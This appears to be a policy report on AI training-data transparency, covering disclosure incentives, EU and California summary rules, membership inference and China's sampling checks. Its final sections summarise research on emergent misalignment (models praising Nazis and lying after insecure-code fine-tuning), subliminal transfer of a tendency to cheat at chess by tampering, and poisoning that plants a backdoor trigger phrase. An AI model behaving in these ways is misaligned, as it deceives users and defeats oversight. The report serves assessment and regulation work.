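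Copyright probably explains more of the silence about training data than the reasons Google gave, which do not mention lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Wan and colleagues name such litigation as an incentive for secrecy. Even developers that give away their models withhold the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that did release its data and training code, though a public body faces different commercial pressures. Developers that release a model but withhold its data can't be trying to stop people copying the model, so they must be protecting the data or themselves. A missing list of sources is therefore mostly a sign of legal exposure,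 and poor evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The effort required is the most believable reason for an omission when the work hasn't been done yet, such as measuring train-test overlap or tracing energy use through a cloud provider. That reason is hard to believe when the results already exist, because reporting them can be quick. IBM reported its risk scores to the Index in seven short lines, one for each type of harm. Companies had four weeks to prepare their reports, with up to two more on request, and one that declined to take part said its team was too busy. Yet Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google or Amazon, took part and came second and third.

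### Why silence might reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when sellers know more about their goods than buyers do, a seller's silence reveals bad news. If sellers can prove at no cost that their products are good, buyers should assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide.

Suppose five developers have models with risk levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its model's level and wants to look as safe as possible. It may publish the true level or stay silent, but it can't lie. The assessor knows that the five levels exist but not which developer has which.

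1. If all five stay silent, the assessor assigns each the average risk, 3. The developers at 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. The silent group is now 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. The developer at 3 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 4.5, so the developer at 4 publishes.
4. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, and the assessor knows exactly what its silence means.

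Economists call this unravelling. In any silent group whose members differ in risk, at least one is safer than average and gains by disclosing. If this worked for AI, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws, because they could assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

Several of the argument's premises fail here. One is that disclosure does a developer no harm. Suppose instead that publishing hurts a developer as much as looking 1.2 levels riskier would, perhaps because of lawsuits or lost secrets. The developer at 1 still publishes, since it would otherwise look two levels riskier than it is. The average risk of the silent developers rises to 3.5, so the developer at 2 publishes too. That leaves the developers at 3, 4 and 5, whose average is 4. The developer at 3 would look only one level safer by publishing, which doesn't make up for the harm. It stays silent and the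 process stops, so an assessor can't tell a developer of middling risk from the most dangerous one.

The argument also requires that outsiders can check what a developer publishes. They often can't, as with Anthropic's mistaken statement about the puzzles on which it had trained Claude Opus 4.5. If nobody can check, the developer of a dangerous model can issue a reassuring statement as easily as any other developer, and an assessor can no longer infer from silence that a model is among the most dangerous.

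A developer may omit information because it doesn't have it. IBM and Writer told the Index team that they lacked information from business customers about how much people used their models and for what purposes. Similarly, a developer that never ran a dangerous-capability test isn't hiding a bad result, although a regulator may find an untested model as worrying as one that did badly.

Someone must also notice the omission and penalize the developer for it. There is some evidence that this happens when customers ask questions. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so wants more information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include some of the largest developers,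 all ranked in the middle. They seem to want to avoid a very low score but to have little reason to seek a high one.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers agree on what counts as good news, but the audiences for AI disclosures do not. A high score for finding software flaws may impress a customer and alarm a regulator. A list of books in the training data helps both a researcher and an author who is suing the developer. When a developer withholds information because of one audience, all the others have to guess what it withheld.

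Inferring a bad result from an omission works fairly well for ordinary ability tests, which are easy to publish and good for sales. If a developer reports twenty benchmark scores but omits a well-known one that it included last time, the assessor can reasonably guess that the result was disappointing.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Silence can therefore be evidence without being proof, and its strength depends on how often developers of *safe* models are silent too. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous models whose developers stay silent, and s the share of safe models whose developers do. Then the probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous is:

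p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and developers publish no safety results for 60% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 60 of those have no published results. The other 900 are safe, and 360 of those have none. So 60 of the 420 models without results are dangerous, or about 14%, which is only about four percentage points higher than the estimate before the assessor knew that results were missing.

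Now suppose developers stay silent about only 5% of safe models, which is 45 models instead of 360. Of the 105 models without results, 60 are now dangerous, or 57%. Silence is stronger evidence of danger than before because developers report results for more of the safe models, while their reporting on dangerous models hasn't changed.

These percentages are invented, but SemiAnalysis provides a real one. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, or 95%. If 10% of the 857 were dangerous, and all the dangerous ones were among the 813, a missing disclosure would raise the estimated chance that a release was dangerous only from 10% to about 10.5%. A missing disclosure barely helps distinguish one model from another when nearly all of them lack one. It would be much more informative if the developer had published a card on release day for years.

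An assessor should also avoid counting the same silence many times. In the example with 60% and 40%, silence multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Applying that factor separately to each of the 27 indicators that Anthropic called proprietary would multiply the odds by more than 50,000, which is absurd. The 27 answers probably come from one company policy, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 27.

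*Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about their models after release, warns that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct or an intention to deceive. That is a sensible rule for judging companies, but an assessor can still raise a model's estimated risk a little when results are missing, because the estimate concerns the model and not anyone's motives.

### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

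An assessor will rarely know the true values of d and s, but the details of an omission help them judge whether a safe developer would have made it.

When a redaction is justified, the developer usually marks where it removed something, describes the kind of material and gives a reason, as California law now requires of frontier developers. It is more suspicious when a developer drops a test from one card to the next without comment. The reason should also fit the item withheld. Google's worry about data poisoning is a relevant reason to withhold a list of websites, but one sentence about proprietary information can't justify withholding 27 different subjects equally well.

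The amount a developer removed can help show whether a hazard explains the omission. A developer worried about biological weapons can remove the protocols and still publish the scores. If the scores are missing too, the hazard doesn't explain their absence, and the assessor should ask whether the developer publishes scores from the same set of tests when they are reassuring. Publishing only the good results is probably the clearest sign of a convenient redaction, though an outsider may need access to the full set of results to see it.

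An assessor can also compare an omission with the developer's past disclosures. OpenAI had already named its computing provider in 2024, so keeping the same provider secret a year later would protect very little. A change of provider or a new contract might justify the secrecy, and the company could say so. Comparisons with other developers need more care, because IBM's openness about a $10 million model does not show that a frontier developer could safely publish the same facts.

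The most practical test is to offer a more private way to disclose. A developer that cites competition, hazardous detail or the risk of attack should be willing to show the material to a regulator or auditor who must keep it secret and can protect it. Lawsuits are a partial exception, since a developer may fear that a court will order the regulator to hand over the documents. Few developers of safe models would have reason to refuse once the regulator has dealt with their stated objection, so a refusal at that point makes the case look more like the 57% example than the 14% one.

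## Checking a public summary of training data

The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Each law lists what the summary must cover, so an outsider can spot a missing item. Checking whether the information supplied is true is much harder.

### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies that give their models away, to summarise its training content on a standard form. The European Commission published the form on July 24, 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The form covers all stages of training, but not documents that a model looks up while answering a user, unless the model also learns from them.

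| Part of the form | What the developer must publish | What can stay vague |
|---|---|---|
| **1. General information** | Names of the developer and model; any existing model it modifies; the date it reached the EU market; types of media, with a size range for each; languages; the month data collection ended | Exact sizes, and the share from each source |
| **2.1 Public datasets** | A name and link for each "large" dataset | Smaller datasets, which need only a general description |
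| **2.2 Private datasets** | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and for which media; the names of other private datasets if the public already knows of them | Who the licensors are, and the names of datasets not publicly known |
| **2.3 Web crawling** | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and which pages came from any domain |
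| **2.4 User data** | Whether it trained on users' exchanges with the model or data from its other products, and which products | How much data it took |
| **2.5 Synthetic data** | Names of the models on the market that generated it; a description of any others | How much there is |
| **2.6 Other sources** | A description of anything else, such as scanned books | Nearly all the detail |
| **3. Processing** | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | How the filters work and what they missed |

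The size ranges are very wide. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 billion tokens, would fall into the middle range, as would the 1.2 trillion tokens that AI21 Labs reported in 2024. Maynard, who collected published summaries and wrote about them on a personal website, found that the ranges did little to distinguish developers. The clearest difference was that Google, Meta and OpenAI reported training on images, audio and video, while the developers of open models reported only text.

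A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Developers may not split a dataset to get under the limit. But a developer that used 40 equally sized public text datasets, each 2.5% of the total, would not have to name any of them.

The rule on web domains has more serious problems. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the advocacy group Open Future criticised the rule's wording. The template the group had proposed with Mozilla would have required a separate list of top domains for each type of media. The official form instead requires the top 10% "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a developer could read as allowing one combined list. If text dominates that list, the sites that supplied a model's images may not appear. The form also doesn't specify how to measure content, so video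 sites could crowd out text sites if the developer uses file size.

The list also covers only pages that the developer or its contractors crawled. A developer that trains on a ready-made copy of the web, such as Common Crawl, names that dataset under 2.1 and doesn't have to list any domains from it.

The Commission justifies much of this vagueness as protection for trade secrets. It requires the most detail about public datasets, which anyone can already inspect, and very little about licensed ones, because the rights holders signed the contracts and know what they licensed. That reasoning works for a publisher checking on its own books, but a risk assessor has no contract to consult and learns only that the developer licensed some text or images. The section on processing also excludes how the developer selects data to make a model more capable, which an assessor would particularly want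 to know.

### What California asks for

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that a developer must cover on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected and first used it. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but makes no general exception for small companies or downloadable models.

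AB 2013 requires more detail than the EU form on a few points, such as who owns the datasets. But it doesn't expressly require a list of domains or the names of crawlers, and it has no standard format. Shen and colleagues point out that California's earlier privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and that critics called them "functionally useless".

The two laws treat older models differently. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 1, 2022. In the EU, models released on or after August 2, 2025 need a summary when they reach the market, while the European Commission has given developers of earlier models until August 2, 2027. A chatbot from 2023 has therefore needed a California summary since January 2026, but its underlying model may not have an EU summary until well into 2027. Open Future warned that developers might present new models as updates to old ones to get the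 later EU deadline. If a developer can't recover some of the information about an older model, its EU summary must say so and justify the gap.

### Filed, thin and missing summaries

For months after the EU duty began, several leading developers published only a few sentences about their data. Open Future quoted these sentences in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). For GPT-5, OpenAI listed public internet information, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google listed similar categories for Gemini 3 Pro, as did Mistral for Mistral 3 Large. None of the three had completed the form, although all had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

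That changed shortly before August 2, 2026, the date on which the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, gained the power to fine developers. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, states that the types and quantities of data it describes also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. An assessor of a later release should check the summary's date. The Commission requires an update every six months when further training changes the content, or sooner if the change is significant.

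As enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Luna summary may also cover Sol, since a developer can use one summary for several models if the content is identical. Even then, the Commission wants the summary to name each model it covers.

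The Lab's running list of models for which it could not find a summary, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Granite 4.1 Vision. Granite comes from IBM, the top scorer in the transparency index, so a good overall record does not guarantee that a particular document exists. There is no central register, and Maynard found several summaries only by working backwards from an academic survey and from model cards. An assessor who reports a summary as missing should record where they looked and when.

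Some published summaries omit important information. The Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok described no relevant measures, such as removing child sexual abuse material, under the heading on illegal content. A reader can't tell whether xAI has no such measures or failed to describe them, but a regulator can ask xAI about this specific omission.

In California, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted statements. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed, with some information on how the company acquired and processed its data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, so readers can't connect the information to a particular model. OpenAI also grouped its systems together. According to Shen and colleagues, none of the three statements was specific enough to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data.

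### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts protect less strongly than other speech, and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to reveal.

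Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. But a broad ruling on free speech could also threaten SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by frontier developers, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

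xAI's trade-secret argument has some force against a detailed list of sources. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. It has much less force against the kind of statement companies have actually posted. xAI's own names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Open Future suspects that the major developers all pre-train on much the same public web data, in which case even full domain lists would give away little. That was speculation in December 2025, and it wouldn't apply to licensed data or to a developer's methods of filtering.

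### Testing a summary against the model

Suppose a developer denies training on a publisher's novels. The publisher can't see the dataset, but it may be able to look for traces of the novels in the model. Membership inference is a family of tests for whether a particular text was in the training data. A simple version works as follows:

1. The tester feeds a passage to the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it.
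2. The tester combines these into a score called the loss: −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ), where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of one token. The loss is low when the model predicts the passage well.
3. The tester compares the loss with a baseline, such as another model's loss on the same passage. A proverb has a low loss in almost any model, so the score means little on its own.
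4. If the loss is far enough below the baseline, the tester concludes that the passage was probably in the training data.

The test can flag a text that the developer never used, perhaps because the text resembles others in the dataset. It can also miss a text that the developer did use, because a document may appear only once among trillions of training tokens and leave little trace in the model.

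Researchers often report accuracy as the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on models with known training data and found that most barely beat guessing. Some better results in earlier work were misleading because the texts from outside the training data were also newer, so the tests could have been detecting a text's date rather than whether the model had seen it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs much more computation. They trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, and still scored below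 0.7 under realistic conditions.

A test of about that quality might catch 20% of training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of others. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test flags 20 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Fewer than a third of the 65 flagged books are in the training data, and the test misses 80 that are. Such a result could justify further investigation, but it couldn't show that the developer's statement was false.

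Getting the model to recite a passage is stronger evidence that it was trained on that passage, but it isn't conclusive either. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models completed passages word for word even though the usual search for matching strings of words didn't find those passages in the training data. The models had pieced the text together from fragments. Conversely, a developer that trained on a reworded copy could truthfully report no exact matches.

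A publisher with a large collection can do better by pooling weak evidence from many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared the texts under suspicion with similar ones that the model could not have seen. This method correctly distinguished training data from unused data across the parts of a large public dataset, with no false alarms. To use it, the publisher would need suitable unseen texts, such as unpublished drafts in the same style. Rights holders can also place unique strings, called canaries, in their work before publishing it. If a model later shows signs of having been trained on a canary, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. However, the developer might strip out the strings before training, and tests that use token probabilities are impossible on a service that doesn't reveal those probabilities.

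### Why omissions are harder to find

If a developer claims to have used a certain public dataset, a tester can download that dataset and test the model on it. If the summary omits a dataset, the tester must guess which text to obtain before running the same unreliable tests.

People who know a subject well can sometimes see that a list is too short. In a copyright case against Meta, plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, among its training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge thought it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only nine. The judge's doubt did not prove that Meta had used more, but the plaintiffs could dispute the number because Meta had listed specific issues instead of disclosing only "publications".

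The EU form lets a developer leave out websites below the top 10%, so a website's absence from the list is not evidence of deceit. It is more useful to compare the summary with outside records, such as lawsuits, announced licensing deals and website access logs. The AI Accountability Lab did this and found that none of the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it assessed.

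Developers also have a financial reason to omit information. Breaches of AB 2013 would probably fall under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Shen and colleagues note that a developer might rationally risk a penalty for poor disclosure rather than risk giving evidence to a copyright owner.

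### China's sampling rule

China requires companies to complete a security assessment, including checks of the training data, before they launch a generative AI service to the public. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, specifies two checks on the training data. People must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must pass. Keyword filters and other software must check a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which include discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and content that the state considers subversive. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on November 1, 2025, so anyone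 assessing a current service should check the thresholds against its text.

A random sample is good at measuring common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If p is the share of bad items in a dataset, the chance that a sample of n items contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 items in a dataset is bad, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes at least one bad item is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only 1 in a million is bad, the chance falls to 0.4%, even though a dataset of a billion items would contain about 1,000 bad ones. The reviewers would need to examine about 3 million items for a 95% chance of finding one.

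The pass mark makes the human check even more lenient. A company can find 160 bad items among the 4,000 and still pass, so the check can catch a badly contaminated dataset but is unlikely to exclude a handful of illegal images. The software check examines far more items. A 10% sample of the billion-item dataset would contain about 100 of the 1,000 bad ones, but the check would find only those the software recognises.

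Both calculations assume that the company draws its sample from everything it trained on. If it leaves a collection of pirated books out of the pool it samples from, even a perfect inspection of the sample won't reveal them. A regulator using this method should therefore draw its own sample and compare the pool with independent records of what went into training.

### The lesson of food labels

Supporters of training-data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examined how well those labels have worked in the United States, where they became widespread in 1973, and the record is discouraging. In random samples from 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels later abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions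 over misleading labels. Private companies did much of the policing. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

Food is also much easier to check than a model. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but no one can determine a model's training data from its weights nearly as precisely. If US agencies with large scientific staffs could not keep food labels accurate, a state attorney general with few AI specialists will probably struggle to keep training data summaries accurate.

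Labels can also fail by disclosing too much. After US law began requiring food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google takes a similarly low risk when it says its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, because the statement is hard to prove false.

Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers put one agency in charge, fund it properly, set penalties in proportion to the offence and require a standard format. They also want disclosures designed for journalists, researchers and other specialists who can interpret them for the public. The EU meets several of these conditions, with a standard form, a named enforcer and fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the AI Office will not check whether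 a developer trained on particular works, so the office may approve a complete and plausible form that contains false entries.

### What rights holders can still learn

An accurate summary is quite useful to authors and publishers, even if it is general. If it names a public dataset, they can often download the dataset and search it for their work. A news publisher can look for its own domain in the list of top sites. If the domain isn't listed, the publisher can ask the developer about it. The Commission recommends that developers answer such requests from rights holders, but they don't have to.

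The crawler's name and dates of operation may be the most useful details. Website owners can search their server logs for the pages the crawler took during that period. They can then check whether they had already opted out of such collection, and compare the logs with the developer's account of how it respects opt-outs. This check doesn't depend on membership inference or the developer's goodwill, and it may reveal a false statement that no test of the model could detect.

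AB 2013 gives creators less information, but Popular AI notes that an illustrator might still find a dataset source and a collection period to investigate. Suing under that law is harder, because a private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, separate from any loss caused by the training. The plaintiff could seek an injunction or restitution but not civil penalties. Shen and colleagues therefore expect most creators to sue under copyright or privacy law instead, where the summary can help them decide whether a case is worth bringing.

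## Inferring a model's abilities and behaviour from its training data

A model's training data is fairly good evidence of its specialised knowledge, but poor evidence of its skills and behaviour. A regulator with a complete and truthful copy of the data could answer many of the copyright and privacy questions that a public summary leaves open. The regulator would learn less about whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and even less about whether it deceives its users.

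### What filtering can show

If a developer removes all the detailed text on a hazardous subject from a model's training data, the model should know little about that subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. The team came from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

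The filter first searched every document for terms typical of the subject. About 92% of documents had fewer than two such terms and stayed in the dataset. The strict version removed all the others. In a looser version, used only for the last phase of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

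The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on relatively harmless biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers used harder subsets that were less easy to game. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

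The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for downloadable models, which anyone can fine-tune.

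The filtered models still answered questions about hazardous information well when the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt. An added safeguard blocked this, but it failed once the researchers combined the supplied text with fine-tuning. Readers can therefore learn little from a record of the training data about what a model could do with a search engine.

The resistance to fine-tuning also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more, and that finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle. They did not test whether any model could help make a real weapon.

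Later work suggests that filtering could work even better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, removing whole documents set back medical learning as much as cutting training computation about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens set it back as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Both effects grew with model size, though even the largest model was tiny by frontier standards.

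The gap between the two methods suggests that models learn from fragments inside otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. A list of sources, or even of documents, would not reveal such fragments.

The training method matters too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data while also suppressing medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. Two developers could therefore publish identical descriptions of their filtered data but release models that differ greatly in how well they resist tampering.

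Filtering training data is less reliable against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a small set of documents but can learn a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

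When a developer says it "filtered harmful content", an assessor should ask what and how much it removed, by what method, and how it checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned such filtering by 2025, but none had answered these questions precisely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and adds that future filtering will detect "individual harms", so a reader should not assume that the current filter removed hazardous biology.

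### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model wrote insecure code, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment* how it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it.

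How often it happened depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate, and it is still high for a dataset that gave no hint of Nazis or medicine.

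Follow-up studies disagree about which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, as it found that alignment scores fell in all four large model families it tested. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a model's apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples was largely due to differences in answer length.

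Schreiber and Goldstein found that a model can become misaligned during fine-tuning even when the training data stays the same, which makes it especially hard to judge a model by its data. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. After eight steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill and showed no significant broad misalignment, but by the end of the 40 steps it was clearly misaligned.

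Data that looks good can also have bad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most upvoted answers, which an inspector would probably have approved, caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

Developers normally mix any bad examples with far more good ones, and this appears to help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment could remain without showing up on the usual test questions. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90%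 of the mixture was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code, and it was 31% for GPT-4.1.

Data disclosure can help assessors decide what to test. An assessor who knows that a dataset contains flawed code can write test prompts that resemble that code, even though they can't predict how the model will behave. Without the disclosure, the assessor might run only the standard questions and find nothing.

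### Traits that pass between models

Many developers now train models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation when a "student" learns to imitate a "teacher". Alex Cloud and co-authors found in 2025 that a student can pick up more than the output appears to contain. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

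1. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked this student to name its favourite animal, and compared it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

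For several animals, the student picked up the teacher's preference after training only on numbers. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning. The effect was larger for politicians. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, versus 0.06% for the comparison student. For a few animals the preference went down, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

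Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, while guessing scores 0.5. Even full access to a dataset might not reveal a trait passed on through such numbers.

Animal preferences are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tendency to cheat can transfer too. The teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers also passed on a conditional rule. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

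Some evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training all the weights of a small model.

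Whether a trait can pass between unrelated models is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model, OLMo. Tang and colleagues found some transfer, but it was much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical gain was about 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and the typical gain was less than one percentage point.

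An assessor should therefore pay attention to the names of the teacher models, which the EU form requires for models on the market. If the teacher is an earlier version of the same model, that version's test results may be more informative than the text it generated.

In on-policy distillation, there is no teacher's text to inspect, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would give to each possible next token. The Beam report describes combining two teachers in this way, and Tang and colleagues showed that preferences can also pass from teacher to student this way. A list of datasets would not show what the student had learned from the probabilities.

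### A few documents among billions

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tiny share of a dataset has only a tiny influence. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing a few planted documents. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

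About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and planted text made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed *percentage* of the data, in which case very large datasets would have offered some protection.

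A random sample of 4,000 items, the size that China's rules require for human review, would almost certainly miss so few documents. A regulator with the whole dataset would have these documents but would still need to recognise them. Ordinary tests of the model would probably miss the behaviour too, because the testers would not know the phrase.

The experiment shows that a few hundred bad documents can affect a model's behaviour even among billions, but it does not show that anyone could plant a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model. Gibberish is a simple response to teach, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that follows pre-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

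### Abilities that don't come from the listed text

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model problems and sets up a way to grade its answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. A data list can include the problems, but it won't show the methods the model found for solving them.

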